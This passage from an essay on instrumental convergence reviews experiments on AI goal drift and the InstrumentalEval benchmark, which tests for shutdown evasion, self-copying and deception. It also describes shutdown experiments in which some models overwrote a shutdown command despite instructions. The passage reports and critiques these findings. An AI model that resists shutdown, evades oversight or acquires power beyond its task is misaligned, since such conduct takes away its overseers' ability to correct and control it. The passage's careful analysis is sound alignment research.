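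*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, tests more directly whether pursuing a means changes what an agent does later. Its agents had the goal of minimising emissions, but first pursued profit as a means to that goal and then had to switch back. All the agents except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from their original goal, and the longer they had pursued profit, the further they drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or over 90,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

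This looks like a means becoming an end, and the agents' stated goals matched their actions. But language models tend to continue patterns already in their context, and a long record of chasing profit is one. The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting, which suggests inertia more than a new desire. The change also took place within a single session, so it is weak evidence about what training does to a model's lasting goals. All these agents are now several generations old.

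Most other experiments don't separate means from ends. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published the InstrumentalEval benchmark to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used it in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

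In the last of those stages, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 25.0% of tasks after learning from example answers, and in 38.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in the final stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end. A larger model from the same family went from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the team tested it at only two points.

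These figures are uncertain. Another language model judged the answers, and a second judge agreed with it only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the peak. With 76 tasks, changing one verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour. One is a question about how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice, so a model that answers deviously may just be following the prompt.

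The final fall counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence against Turner's argument, which is about tasks where gaining power helps. Solving an equation gives a model no reason to acquire money or computers, so we wouldn't expect this kind of training to teach it to value them. No version of the benchmark makes the behaviour useless while keeping the rest of the task the same, so we can't tell from the results whether the model sought power as a means or as an end.

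Azarm and Wei come closer to measuring power-seeking as an end, because they define it as gaining resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. But an agent may take more than it needs as a precaution, so even this excess could be a means. Their low figures don't seem to be due to the test missing cases, since it detected every case when they explicitly told models to seek power.

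Shutdown experiments have a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models solving a series of maths problems were told halfway through to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. But even a model that understood the instructions perfectly might have stayed on to finish the problems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues more generally that a system may have reason to stay active because it has a goal to complete, not because it finds existence desirable. A better test would tell the model to shut down after the last problem, when it had nothing left to do.

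None of the experiments described here shows or rules out that training has made a language model want power as an end. Showing it would require training a model on many tasks in which power helps, then testing whether it still seeks power in new tasks where power clearly doesn't help.

### How far final goals would converge

If training, imitation or selection did make power an end, it would probably be one end among several. The maze agent still opened chests, and people who enjoy being rich usually want other things too. The agent's behavior would depend on how much it cared about each end. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, whether the agent tries to survive depends on all its goals and their weights.

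The boats give an idea of how much the weight matters. A boat with an anchor has eleven places to end up: the nine islands, shutdown and the bay. Suppose we draw the reward of each independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then add a bonus b to the bay because every boat has come to like keeping its options open. The probability that the bay is best is then

b + (1 − b¹¹)/11

With no bonus, the probability that the bay is best is 1/11, or about 9%. With a bonus of 0.1, it is about 19%, so about four in five boats still give up their options even though every boat values options for their own sake. The probability is about 59% with a bonus of 0.5, and the bay is certain to be best only when the bonus reaches 1. Land's conclusion requires a bonus that large, and the routes described here give no reason to expect one.

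The size of the bonus would also differ between agents. A system trained to run a business would have many more chances to come to value money for its own sake than one trained to prove theorems, and some developers might work harder than others to prevent this.

The shared value would most likely be agent-relative too, meaning that each agent would want power for itself. Training rewards an agent for having resources it can use itself, power-hungry characters in books mostly want power for themselves, and selection favours systems that spread copies of themselves. Agents that share such a value could become rivals.
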